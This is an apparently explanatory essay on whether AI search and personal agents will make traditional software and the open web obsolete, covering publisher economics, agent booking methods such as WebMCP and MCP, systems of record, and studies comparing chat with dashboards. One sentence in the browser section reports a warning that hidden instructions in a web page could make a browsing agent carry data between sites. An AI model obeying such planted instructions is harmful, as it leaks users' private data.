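# Will AI make traditional software and the open web obsolete?

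## What software and the open web are, and what it would mean for them to become obsolete

Since the 1990s, people have done most of their work and errands on computers by running programs and visiting web pages. Traditional software consists of programs that a company builds in advance for many users, with fixed screens that a person operates, such as a spreadsheet, a banking app or a program for filing travel expenses. The open web consists of pages that anyone can reach with an address and a browser, and that anyone can link to, without a platform's permission. AI systems have begun to answer some of the questions that people used to take to websites and to carry out some of the tasks that people used to do in apps. Some observers conclude that software and the open web will become obsolete, and in 2026 investors drove down the share prices of many software companies, partly because of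 that fear.

A newspaper's front page, a Wikipedia entry, a government form and a hobbyist's page on beekeeping are all part of the open web. A post that only logged-in members of a social network can see is not, because the company that runs the network decides who sees it and on what terms. An article behind a paywall is partly open, because anyone can link to it but only subscribers can read it.

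### Crawling, links and visitors

Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist at the CERN physics laboratory, proposed the web in 1989. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) traces the web's openness to his principle that any client (a program, such as a browser, that requests a page) should be able to retrieve any resource without negotiating first. People can open a site, and other sites can link to it, without a contract. The drawback is that most of the people and programs that read a site have no agreement with it and so owe it nothing. The paper adds that the web's builders assumed readers would be human. Web pages arrange text and pictures for people to look at, and many sites use a small puzzle, called a CAPTCHA, to keep programs out.

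People built search engines because the open web has no central catalogue and is hard to search. A search engine runs a crawler, a program that automatically fetches web pages and follows the links on them to find more. The engine stores what the crawler finds in an index, like the index of a book. When someone types a query, the engine looks up matching pages, ranks them (partly by how many other pages link to them) and shows a list of links with a line or two of text under each. A visit to a website through a link on another service is called a referral. A click on an unpaid search result is an organic click, and a search that ends without a click on any result is a zero-click search.

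Since 1994, websites have had one formal way to direct crawlers, which is to post a file called robots.txt that specifies which crawlers may fetch which pages. Crawlers can ignore the file.

Most sites that wanted an audience let search engines crawl their pages, because crawling brought readers. The owner of a recipe site, for example, pays for the ingredients, the photographs and the server. Google copies the pages into its index without paying, and in return sends the site visitors. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, calls this an "implicit contract": "crawl my content, send me visitors". (W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, sets many of the web's technical standards.) No court enforces the contract, but it lasted because both sides gained. Publishers, meaning anyone who produces content for a website, from a news company to a hobbyist, got an audience.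 Google got useful pages to search, and sold advertisements beside the results. That business is still growing. Google's revenue from search and related services was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 12 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

Google remains by far the largest source of visitors to websites, with about 88 percent of referral traffic in the figures Le Hegaret gathers. Those figures come from the networks of companies that protect and deliver websites, so they cover only part of the web. They also show that 52 percent of crawler requests in June 2026 were to collect material for training AI models. Other crawlers fetch pages when a user asks a chatbot a question. A site that allows a search crawler can expect some visitors in return, but Le Hegaret finds no systematic equivalent for AI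 systems.

### How websites and software earn money

Websites that earn money do so mainly through advertising, subscriptions or sales. An advertiser usually pays each time a page shows its ad or a reader clicks on it, so the income of an advertising-funded site rises and falls with its visits. Advertisers are paying for human attention, which a program that reads the page does not supply. A subscription site, such as many newspapers, charges readers by the month or year. It can survive a drop in casual visits for a while, but it finds most of its new subscribers among casual visitors. A site funded by sales may be a shop, or a recipe site that sells its own cookbook and takes a commission when a reader buys a pan through one of its links. Many sites combine all three. Many others earn nothing and are funded by a university, a government or donors, or by owners who run them because they enjoy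 it.

The oldest way to sell software is to license it. The customer pays for the right to run a program on its own computers, and often pays a yearly fee for updates and support. Most business software has since moved to software as a service (SaaS), where customers pay a subscription to use a program that runs on the vendor's computers. Vendors usually charge per seat, meaning for each person licensed to use the program. A firm that gives 200 employees access to its expense program pays for 200 seats, and if it cuts 50 of those employees, it will probably cut 50 seats. Phone apps reach customers mostly through Apple's and Google's app stores. The developer charges for the app, for a subscription or for extras inside it, and the store typically keeps a commission. Free apps tend to make their money from advertising, as free websites do.

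Business software customers pay for more than the screens. The software may also include a system of record, which holds an organisation's authoritative data, such as its accounts or customer list. Other programs can often reach that data through an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another without using its screens. For example, an expense program with an API can accept a claim from a travel-booking program without anyone typing it in. In 2024 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, introduced a related standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which services can use to offer data and actions to AI systems. MCP gives developers a common way to connect AI systems to services, instead of having to write a separate connection for each pair.

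### What AI search and personal agents do

AI search is any service that answers a query with text generated from web pages. The service turns the user's question into one or more searches, collects passages from the pages it finds, and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. Links to some of those pages usually appear in or beside the text. The user gets the answer before the sources, whereas the older results page listed sources for the user to search for an answer.

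Most people encounter AI-generated answers through Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries that Google places on an ordinary results page, usually above the links. Google introduced them to the US public in May 2024. Someone who searches for how long to roast a chicken sees a time and a temperature without opening a recipe site. Several measurements have found fewer clicks where such summaries appear. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports estimates from two firms that measure search, Similarweb and Semrush, that the summaries appear for 43 and 48 percent of all queries.

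AI Mode is Google's separate conversational search interface, where users ask a question, read a longer answer and ask follow-up questions. Google launched it in the United States in May 2025, and PPC Land's *Google AI Mode hits 1 billion users* (2026) reports that queries more than doubled every quarter in its first year. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that the company expanded AI Mode worldwide in October 2025 and had joined it with AI Overviews into a single search experience. A person who starts on an ordinary results page can now move into a chatbot conversation without having planned to.

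When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it answered from what its model had learned in training and could not access current web pages. Within a few months, the start-up Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing had each combined a chatbot with live web search. ChatGPT added a search feature in October 2024.

Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for Google's AI Overviews and more than 1 billion for AI Mode. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to an OpenAI count cited by Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. These are the companies' own numbers, and they measure how many people the products reach more than how regularly people choose to use them. AI Overviews appear without users choosing them, and AI Mode accounted for only 6.8 percent of searches in Similarweb's data for October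 2026, according to Goodwin (2026) in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*.

An AI agent goes a step beyond search. It is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, buying or editing files, to complete a task for a user. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explains the difference with email. A chatbot helps the user word a reply, while an agent can in principle receive the colleague's message, work out a response and send it. OpenAI offered an early agent that operated websites, Operator, to its highest-paying subscribers in January 2025. Personal agents for a wider public, which keep running in the background and have access to the user's accounts, are mostly a product of 2026:

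- Google announced Gemini Spark in May. It runs around the clock on Google's computers, so the user can close the laptop. Pichai said that it would connect to other companies' tools through MCP and work inside the Chrome browser.
- Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and Meta says that it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for them. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, likens it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control the user's email and calendar on command.
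- OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, later in September for subscribers who paid $100 a month. On December 2 it opened them to those who pay $20, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports. They can browse, send email and make purchases, within whatever accounts the user lets them into.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot detects the sale, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. A person doing this would have opened the shop's website at least twice and probably an email program. With the agent, the shop still needs a product page, a policy page and some way to take the request, but the customer may not look at any of them.

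### Three senses of "obsolete"

As that errand shows, "obsolete" can mean that people no longer open something themselves, that customers no longer pay for it, or that nobody produces it any more. Writers often give evidence for one of these outcomes but draw a conclusion about another.

Any one of these can happen to the expense program without the others. Suppose that employees forward their receipts to an agent, which files each claim through the program's API. Hardly anyone opens the program now, but the employer keeps paying for it because it holds the approved claims that auditors ask to see, and the vendor keeps updating its tax rules. Charging per user makes little sense in this case, but the vendor can charge per claim instead.

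Suppose instead that employees still open the program every week, but the vendor now gives it away to sell company credit cards. People still use the software and the vendor still develops it, but customers no longer pay for it. If the vendor dismissed its programmers and only kept the servers running, customers might keep using and paying for the program long after improvements stopped, because moving ten years of records would be painful.

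For much of the open web, the three outcomes are more closely linked. A recipe site funded by advertising loses income when it loses visitors, because advertisers pay only if somebody opens the page. Whether production also stops depends on who runs the site. A company with a test kitchen and salaried cooks would probably close it, while a hobbyist who never earned anything from recipes might carry on for years. A site could also lose its readers but keep an income if an AI company paid to use its recipes. A halt in production may take a long time to show, because old recipes remain online and in the training data of AI models.

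Predictions about software and the web fall into three groups. Some technologists and investors expect agents to replace apps and browsing, so that people stop opening most programs and websites and companies stop renting much of their software. Others expect agents to rely on existing software and websites, so that fewer people look at the screens but customers still pay for the data, rules and services behind them. Many publishers, and some of the people who maintain the web's standards, fear that the open web will lose the income that sustains it, and that people will then produce less of the new material AI systems depend on.

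## The case that AI agents will replace apps and browsing

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that people will soon have little reason to open most apps. In *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, Thompson (2026) predicts that people will interact with AI through messages, that AI will use computers for them, and that "pre-built UI" (user interface screens that a company designs once for all its users) is dead. He considers all three predictions already true in 2026, though he leaves open how far the change has spread.

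Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted in December 2024 that business applications would "collapse" in the era of agents. Independent developers face the same question on a smaller scale. Welty (2026), in *Bring-your-own-agent breaks the app*, describes how he set out to design a meal-planning app and came to doubt that he needed to build one, because an agent might do the job without it. Taken together, the argument has five steps:

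1. People use software to get something done, not for its own sake.
2. Finding the right app, learning its menus and copying details between screens is a cost. People put up with it because computers could not understand a plain request.
3. A language model can take the request in ordinary language, call the services needed to carry it out, and draw a screen on the spot if the user needs one.
4. AI makes software so cheap to write that a program can have a single user.
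5. People start each task by asking their agent, so the company that runs the agent controls which apps, shops and websites get their business.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. If agents misunderstand requests or fail partway through, people will go back to apps, and no agent company will control demand. Steps 1 and 2 prove little by themselves, because people wanted results and disliked menus long before 2026. Thompson once used the same point to defend apps.

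### Apps as a means to a job

In 2013 Facebook launched Home, which filled the screens of Android phones with friends' photos and messages. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that people, not apps, were the centre of the world. Thompson disagreed. He counted 151 apps on his own phone, which he used for 80 jobs, and only four of the icons had to do with people. He argued that phones were popular because they did so many "jobs to be done", a marketing term for whatever a customer wants a product to accomplish. An app was then the quickest way to do most of those jobs, and Home made apps harder to reach.

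Thompson has 689 apps on his phone but rarely opens most of them. He now thinks asking an agent is quicker. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, Thompson writes that apps were "just the vehicle", and that once people can go straight to the job, "it will seem odd they did it any other way".

Welty's meal planner shows how much work apps leave to their users. A household may keep its recipes in one app, its shopping list in another and its plan for the week in a calendar. If someone moves a meal from Tuesday to Friday, the fish may spoil, there may be no leftovers for Wednesday's lunch and the shopping list may need to change. No single app holds all this information, so the person who cooks has to work out what to change. An agent with access to the recipes, the list and the calendar could make the changes after one message.

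The argument is weaker where people enjoy the activity itself. Some people like planning the week's meals, for example, though others would gladly hand that over. Thompson's passage also mentions apps that people open to "entertain themselves", and someone who scrolls through videos for fun has no chore to hand over. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that the company's agent, Muse, would solve problems until only "the wanting and the dreaming" remained. The technology writer John Gruber objected that creating and doing things is what makes life worthwhile (quoted in Reece, 2026).

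### Software for one user

A company that spends a year building an app has to sell it to many people, so it designs screens that suit most of them well enough. If an AI can write a program in an afternoon, the program is worth making for just one user. Thompson (2026), in *Apple and a Hacker’s Future*, describes a status board that he built to display the ideas and projects that his agent writes down for him. When he does something on the board, the agent picks it up. A vendor would struggle to sell this board to anyone else.

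Somebody still has to maintain such a program and the computer it runs on. Thompson's agent did some of that work after attackers broke into his machine through a flaw in Apple's screen-sharing software. The agent found a suspicious change to a startup file, stopped running commands and alerted him. He then used the agent to trace the malware and write a tool to watch for another attack, and he wiped the machine.

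Companies have much more to maintain. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), an interview at Microsoft's Build conference, Nadella says they should buy software whenever building and maintaining their own would cost more. Maintenance includes quickly fixing the security flaws that AI will find, and paying for the AI that fixes them. By that rule, a home-made status board is much easier to justify than a home-made payroll system, because a status board can break for a day without harming anyone.

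### Who controls demand

Thompson uses the word "aggregator" for a company that attracts so many customers that its suppliers become interchangeable. Squishy Computer's *Aggregators aren't open-ended* cites Amazon's merchants and Uber's drivers as examples. A passenger opens Uber without caring which driver comes, so drivers have little bargaining power. Thompson now describes agents as "the ultimate Aggregators".

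A hotel has a lot to lose if he is right. On its own website it can show photographs, offer breakfast and sign guests up for its loyalty scheme. If a guest asks an agent for a quiet room near the station for under $200, the agent draws up the shortlist and may leave the hotel out. The hotel then has to compete on price and on the quality of the data it gives agents. *LLMs complete Aggregation Theory by collapsing the interface layer*, a short note on an essay about software companies, applies this reasoning to software products. Software companies used to have three protections: customers knew where to find them, customers had spent years learning their screens, and they held useful data. Google weakened the first protection, and language models remove the second.

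The agent's maker may not gain the control that suppliers lose. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that OpenAI has built most of an app store, while Apple and Google still own the phones' operating systems and take the payments. The blogger benn, in *Producer theory*, expects agents to work across hundreds of tools. The workplace chat service Slack draws on documents in Notion, Notion draws on conversations in Slack, and ChatGPT draws on both. If people can reach the same services through any of several agents, no agent's maker can dictate terms. Thompson's fifth step therefore holds only if people settle on a single agent and find it hard to leave. They might well do both if an agent has years of their preferences and correspondence.

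### Nadella's version for business software

Nadella made his 2024 prediction on BG2, a podcast by the investors Bill Gurley and Brad Gerstner. Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?* quotes him calling business applications "essentially CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic". CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the four things a program can do with a record. Business logic means the rules about when it may do them. In an expense program, for example, a rule might require a manager to approve any claim above $500.

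At present each program contains its own rules. Nadella expected those rules to move into AI agents, which would read and update many databases regardless of vendor. For example, an employee could tell an agent that a client dinner had gone over budget, and the agent would check the policy, ask the manager for approval, file the claim and update the customer's record. Today that might take three programs. Nadella said that once the rules were in the "AI tier", customers would start replacing the back ends, meaning the databases and servers behind the screens. He did not explain why, but a database without its own rules and screens would presumably be easier to swap for a cheaper one.

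He also thought that most employees had little attachment to existing software interfaces. In the transcript published as Wallstreetcn's *Microsoft CEO Nadella's latest 20,000-word insight* (2024), he said that companies license many SaaS applications that few of their staff use directly. A handful of people enter the data, and everyone else rarely sees it. With an agent, anyone preparing for a meeting can ask what the company's records contain about the person they are meeting.

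Nadella's most quoted example, Excel, fits his prediction less well. He asked why anyone would need Excel and suggested that an AI might one day "generate all of Excel". But most of what he described was Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, working inside Excel as a data analyst would. Fisher (2024), in *Microsoft CEO*, noted at the time that this would transform Excel without replacing it.

### Three ways for an agent to book a trip

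In the same interview, Gerstner asked when he could tell ChatGPT to book the cheapest room at the Four Seasons in Seattle for the following Tuesday. Nadella said acting on the open web was still very hard and guessed it would take another year or two. Companies now sell agents that attempt such tasks, and developers have three main ways to make them work.

#### Operating the page

The agent can use the hotel's website as a person would. It loads the page in a browser and gives the model a screenshot, the page's code or both. The model identifies the box for the arrival date, and the agent clicks it. A calendar opens, so the agent captures the page again and the model looks for Tuesday. The agent repeats this cycle until it reaches the payment page, where it may stop and ask the user for approval.

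This method requires nothing from the hotel, so an agent can try it on any site that a person can use, including a small guesthouse's. But the model has to guess what each control does, and the agent can get stuck when a button moves or a label changes. Salkever (2026) writes in *The Web Is Growing a Second Interface* that the method works "remarkably well until it does not". If the page shows a nightly price without the resort fee, the agent may pick a room that is not the cheapest. The model also has to examine the page again after each click, which takes time and computing power, and some sites block agents altogether.

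#### Calling functions

The hotel can remove this guesswork by offering functions for the agent to call. It can do this through WebMCP, a proposed web standard that Google and Microsoft developed together, according to AgentWiki. Google released an early preview in February 2026.

With WebMCP, the web page itself provides the functions. It registers each one with a name, a description, a list of inputs and the code to run, as specification.website's *WebMCP* explains. The hotel might register a function called "search_rooms" that takes two dates and the number of guests. The browser shows the agent the available functions, the agent calls "search_rooms" for Tuesday, and the page's own code returns the free rooms with their full prices. Developers can write these functions in JavaScript, the web's main programming language, or annotate the page's existing forms, according to PPC Land's *Chrome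 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers' hands at last* (2026).

The agent no longer has to work out the calendar. It also uses the guest's existing login, so it sees any member discount. The guest can watch the page and take over at any point, and Bug0 describes a built-in pause to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions such as payments.

But the hotel has to write the functions and keep them working. Bug0 warns that sites whose rules are mixed into the code for their screens will need rebuilding first. The guest also needs a browser that supports WebMCP. Freshman.tech's *WebMCP* (2026) reports that WebMCP was still experimental in September 2026, when Google was testing it with websites in Chrome. According to Tiwari's *WebMCP in 2026* (2026), Microsoft has run a trial in Edge, but the makers of Firefox and Safari had not committed to the standard by late August.

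An MCP server offers similar functions without a web page. The hotel company runs the server on its own computers, and the agent connects to it directly. AgentWiki repeats an analogy from Google's Chrome team that compares an MCP server to a customer-service call centre and WebMCP to an expert in the shop. The agent can use the server overnight, with no browser open, and combine it with other servers. For example, it might learn from the airline that the flight lands at 11 p.m., check the user's calendar for a breakfast meeting, and choose a room with late check-in near the meeting.

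In return, the guest gives up some oversight, because there is no page to watch and they depend on the agent's account of what it found. The agent can also do only what the hotel offers. If the server has a function for booking but none for cancelling, the agent has to go back to the website or send an email. Companies may also charge for access. In 2024 Nadella expected businesses to license such connections to agents, as the business-software company SAP already did with connectors to its data.

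#### Returning a screen inside the chat

A guest choosing between a view of the bay and a larger bed needs more than a list of prices. MCP Apps, an addition to MCP, lets a service send a small interactive screen into the conversation. For example, when the agent asks a hotel's server for rooms, a panel with photographs and a floor plan appears in the chat. The guest taps a room, and the agent continues with the booking. Salkever suggests using such screens for visual information, company branding and final choices that are easier to make by eye.

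The hotel regains some of the presentation it loses in a text answer, but only inside a chat app that supports these screens, and on the app owner's terms. A guest who compares five hotels may also face five panels with different layouts, a nuisance that agents are meant to remove.

MCP Apps is also in tension with Thompson's claim that the pre-built screen is dead, because the hotel would normally still design the panel in advance. A2UI, a related system from Google, comes closer to what he describes. The agent assembles a screen from an approved catalogue of parts, such as buttons, maps and date pickers, and could put all five hotels into one layout. Restricting the agent to this catalogue prevents it from sending arbitrary code to the user's device, but also limits what the screen can do.

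#### What the user still does

These methods leave open how much the agent decides. Eric Seufert, an analyst who is sceptical of AI shopping, distinguishes three cases. In "hard" agentic commerce, the agent chooses and pays without further input. In "soft" agentic commerce, the user picks from a shortlist and the agent pays. In "agentic discovery", the agent only finds options, and the user pays on the seller's site. Seufert expects discovery to be the main role for agents from outside companies. If he is right, shops would keep their checkout pages and some of their visitors.

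Thompson (2026), in *Agentic Commerce and Cart Construction*, replies that these definitions put too much emphasis on payment. When he built a video studio, his producer spent weeks discussing the layout, measuring the room over video calls and listing the equipment they already had. The producer then filled an online shopping cart, and Thompson clicked "buy". The producer had done nearly all the work Thompson wanted done without paying for anything himself. Thompson says that his own shopping with AI has grown enormously in the same way, and that none of it appears in the figures for agent purchases published by Stripe, a payments company that sponsors his newsletter. If others shop as he does, those figures understate how much agents already do. His shopping also shows that a person can rely heavily on an agent and still complete the purchase on a shop's website.

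### Losing the product or losing the screen

The trip to Seattle supports a weaker claim than the headline prediction. The guest stops looking at the hotel's website and reservation system, but the hotel keeps the reservation system whichever method the agent uses, and keeps the website too if the agent operates the page. The stronger claim is that the product itself disappears, because the agent does the job with general tools or writes its own replacement.

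Many people who expect agents to take over hold only the weaker view. In *The Anything App*, Saxton (2026) compares the change with the arrival of windows and icons, after which the command line remained as a tool for professionals. He expects conversation to do the same to today's screens, which would appear only on demand, while the value shifts to the underlying data. Sam Hall, who runs the start-up Wafer, similarly says in Sacra's *Apps Shift To Backend Services* that he expects apps to become "data providers or back-ends".

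Nadella himself had moved towards this position by the Build conference in 2026. In 2024 he had expected the rules to move out of the applications and customers to start replacing the back ends. At Build he said the data structures beneath SaaS products were worth keeping: "my general ledger better be a general ledger". He also wanted to keep much of the business logic, such as the definitions and measures that companies have built up behind their dashboards. He said vendors would have to separate these layers and sell them in new combinations.

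Nadella had also become less confident that chat could replace screens. Microsoft developers who supervised a hundred coding agents at once could not keep track of them through chat alone, so the company built a new interface. Microsoft sells business software, so Nadella has an obvious interest in its survival, but he had the same interest when he predicted its collapse.

Welty's essay suggests where the stronger claim might hold. Running a house takes a lot of judgment but only modest records, such as warranties, bills, repair histories and plumbers' phone numbers. An agent can manage these with ordinary files and email, so a special home-management app adds little. Following hundreds of news feeds, by contrast, requires fetching every item, removing duplicates and remembering what the user has read. Conventional software does this more cheaply and reliably than a language model that reasons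 through each step. Welty concluded that an agent needs a dedicated program only when a task combines difficult judgment, a lot of structured data and a lot of routine automation.

By that test, meal planners, packing lists and home inventories are at risk as products, while accounting systems and airline reservations are much safer. Even if a task passes the test, a new app for it may not have a market, because the agent might use an existing program. Anyone selling a new feed reader in 2026, for example, has to explain why an agent could not run an old one.

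## The case that software and websites will remain underneath the agents

An agent that runs an old feed reader still needs the feed reader. Many people who reject the idea that software is ending start from this point. One of the best known is Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst and former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Big Medium's *What Does AI Do to Software* quotes him counting "software is dead" among the "stupid ideas" about AI.

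The case rests on four claims. Agents need shared records and fixed rules to act on. Browsers already solve problems that a replacement would have to solve again. Conversation is a poor way to do many tasks. Companies that buy software are also buying support and someone to hold responsible. Each claim is a reason to keep a different part of software or the web, so one can fail without the others. For example, a bank would still need its ledger even if agents learned to generate good screens.

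### Shared records and fixed rules

If two guests' agents request a hotel's last room at the same moment, the hotel needs one reservation system that gives the room to exactly one of them, however clever the agents are. Amble (2026) argues in *Is Software Losing Its Head?* that agents make the rules and permissions in a system of record more important, because agents need them spelled out to act safely. Amble is an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, which backs software companies. Stearns writes on his personal blog that people working together have always had to agree on what is true and keep track of who did what, and that giving everyone an agent does not change this.

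Some of the rules have to be fixed code, meaning a program that performs the same steps every time it gets the same input. Each month, for example, a payroll program multiplies an employee's hours by their rate, applies the year's tax bands, deducts the pension contribution and records the payment. An auditor who repeats the calculation two years later has to get the same figure to the cent. When a bank ledger program transfers $100 between accounts, it must also complete both the withdrawal and the deposit, or neither.

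A language model samples each piece of its output from a range of probable ones, so the same request can lead to different steps. Developers can turn this randomness down to zero, but *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma et al., 2026) cites tests from 2024 in which accuracy still varied by up to 15 percent between runs. Models have improved a great deal since then, but *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that improvement will not solve this problem, because a loop or a branch is correct only if it runs exactly as specified, and sampling cannot guarantee that. The paper calls giving such steps to a model "a category error". Human clerks make mistakes too, which is one reason they use payroll software instead of working out the tax themselves.

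The agent is useful for the work around the calculation. If an employee writes that she is starting parental leave mid-month, an agent can ask for the exact date, find the policy that applies and enter the change. Before the payroll run, it can point out that a colleague's overtime is triple last month's. Robert Kugel of ISG Research expects this division of labour to last, with agents coordinating work across applications and the applications executing each step. He says that "close enough" will not do in accounting or supply chains.

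The payroll program can also limit the agent, for instance by letting it propose a pay rise but not approve one. Users might not set such limits themselves. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues asked 73 students to manage posts and user accounts in a web application in *Delegating or Doing?* (2026). Those who had an AI assistant used it for deletions about as often as for looking things up, although the researchers counted only messages and could not tell how carefully people wrote them. Amble thinks that establishing which agents may do what, and on whose behalf, is one of the hardest unsolved problems, and that a system of record that solved it would be very hard to displace.

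People who expect agents to replace software can accept all this and answer that agents will write the fixed code. Trooskens and colleagues, several of whom work at the company XY.AI Labs, tested a system that uses a model once, as a programmer:

1. The model writes a function of 20 to 50 lines, which the system inserts into a template that engineers have already tested.
2. The system scans the code for security flaws, checks its syntax, runs it on test cases and compares the output with known correct answers.
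3. If the code fails, the model tries again. If it passes, it runs from then on without the model deciding what to do next.

On 400 tasks that required calling the right function with the right inputs, the system completed 96 percent. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), about as many as the model would have used to handle 17 transactions directly, and running the code took none. Invoices were harder because their layouts vary and scanning garbles the text. The fixed code had to call a model to read each one, and it scored 80 percent on key fields such as the date and the total, the same as the model alone. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) proposes a more gradual route, in which an agent first does a job by reasoning through it, and the system later turns the steps that prove reliable into a fixed workflow.

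This is a good answer to the claim that only software companies can produce reliable code. On this argument, though, payroll still needs a fixed program, which somebody has to check whenever the tax rules change. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in Fowler's *Fragments* (2026), argues that AI has made things much cheaper to generate but no cheaper to verify. A company can verify a payroll program fairly easily by comparing its results with last month's payslips. It is harder to check a program against rules that nobody has written down. Amble gives the example of a sales system in which deals above $100,000 need a vice-president's approval, and discounts for prestigious customers can bypass the finance department only at the end of a quarter. She estimates that AI makes roughly the first 80 percent of a system of record cheaper to recreate, but that a product without the exceptions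 and approvals in the other 20 percent can be useful without fully replacing the original.

By her reasoning, some systems are easier to replace than others. A company can replace its recruitment software with some pain, because hardly anyone reads a candidate's file after the hiring decision. Replacing the system that holds its accounts is harder, because auditors and regulators depend on them. She compares it to "open-heart surgery while the patient is running a marathon". Even there, a new supplier could win the business. *The Interface Is No Longer the Product*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, predicts that developers will build products around a "source of truth" that agents can safely inspect and change. That would preserve the record, but a different company might keep it.

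### What a browser already does

In an October 2026 paper for the W3C, Le Hegaret thinks it unlikely that MCP will ever provide endpoints (addresses where an agent can reach a service) on the scale of websites. He recalls that a year earlier, the common expectation was that agents would bypass browsers and connect to services through APIs and MCP servers. He argues that service providers still rely on websites because the browser has already solved several problems that direct connections raise again.

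An agent booking a room at a small guesthouse it has never dealt with can find the site through a search engine or a link. The browser checks the site's certificate, which confirms that the agent has reached the address shown, but not that the owner is honest. The browser also runs the page's code in a sandbox, which keeps the code from reading the user's files or the bank page open in another tab. It sends the user's saved login only to that site. If the site asks for a payment, the user can take over on the same page.

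A direct connection needs its own directory of servers, a way to tell the guesthouse's real server from a fraudster's, a login, and a screen for approvals. A large hotel chain has good reason to pay for all that. But a guesthouse already needs a website for its human guests, and a separate server is an extra cost with an uncertain return.

That cost may not stay high. Dizon and colleagues connected an assistant to their application's existing API through MCP with few changes to the application. The number of endpoints may also matter less than Le Hegaret's comparison suggests, because people do much of their business with a few large companies. *Nicht mehr suchen, sondern wollen* (Fehrensen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps. That is far fewer than the number of websites, but it could cover a large share of many people's errands. Amble writes that an agent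 "doesn't need a browser".

The W3C sets standards for the web, so it has a stake in the browser's survival, but Le Hegaret can point out that every major AI platform now offers a browser or a way to use one. The companies would have little reason to do this if direct connections were enough. Agents will probably connect directly to the services people use most and use the browser for everything else. WebMCP, which puts functions for agents inside the web page, would make the distinction between the two methods even less clear.

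The browser's protections are weaker when an agent operates it, though. The sandbox stops one site's code from reading another site's data, but an agent that reads both sites can carry information between them. Le Hegaret warns that hidden instructions in a page could make it do so. Even if the browser survives, people may not look at the pages, because an agent can load the guesthouse's site on a remote server and show the guest only a price.

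### Where conversation falls short

Evans (2023) argued in *Unbundling AI* that the empty text box of a chatbot that can do anything gives users little help in deciding what to ask for. Excel also starts from an empty grid, but it offers templates that the user can change bit by bit. With a chatbot, the user rewrites the request and waits to see what comes back, which Evans likened to the game Battleship. He thought that memorising special phrasings to get good results was a return to typed commands, which screens with buttons had replaced. He expected companies to turn the most useful prompts into buttons again.

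Evans has largely kept to this view. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026), he says that a screen lets people find functions without memorising commands, which is how Office can have 500 buttons. It also records a decision, because if a screen for paying suppliers has five buttons, somebody has worked out which five steps the job needs. When OpenAI launched Dots in the autumn, Evans wrote in his newsletter that users still faced "the same blank screen problem we've had since 2022", as Fehrensen quotes him.

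Experiments give him partial support. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts and tables for three tasks about a factory (*Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, 2026). Each task required finding and combining more information than the one before. The table shows the estimated averages.

| Task | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard |
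|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 81 seconds | 118 seconds | 93% | 86% |
| Medium | 209 seconds | 181 seconds | 87% | 83% |
| Hard | 380 seconds | 339 seconds | 47% | 50% |

Only the differences on the simple task are statistically clear. Participants found the chatbot less tiring throughout, but this advantage also shrank as the tasks got harder. The researchers think this is because a dashboard shows many figures at once, so people can compare them, while a chatbot gives one answer at a time. In a smaller companion study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), people said the chatbot took less effort, but it was clearly faster in only two of four tasks.

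Dizon and colleagues also found almost no difference in speed. Students who used only the screens averaged 48 seconds per task, and those told to rely on the assistant averaged 47. The second group clicked about six times per task instead of ten, though some of them hardly used the assistant. The evidence on editing is thinner. *Designing Effective LLM-Assisted Interfaces for Curriculum Development* (2025) describes a study in which 12 experts worked faster and were more satisfied with DirectGPT, which keeps the model's output on display, than with a conventional interface.

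These experiments test chat as a way of operating software while the user waits. They provide less evidence about handing over a whole job. An agent that compares 40 insurance policies overnight saves its user time even if the conversation about them is clumsy. Dizon and colleagues also used a small, fast model, and a stronger one might have done better.

Conversation may even be the better way to find out what one wants. Evans points out in the Stratechery interview that Amazon sells hundreds of millions of products but cannot give a useful personal recommendation to someone who just wants a new winter coat. A model that looked at the person's Instagram photos might be able to give one.

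Web pages that a model generates on demand are a more serious challenge to Evans. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) had Google's models write a complete interactive web page for each request. Raters preferred the page to formatted chat text in 82.8 percent of comparisons and to the top Google result in 90 percent, which should worry website owners. But they preferred pages made by human developers in 50 percent of comparisons and the generated ones in 35 percent, with the rest tied. The ratings also didn't account for waiting time, because raters saw finished pages, which often took a minute or two to generate. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that people preferred generated interfaces to chat.

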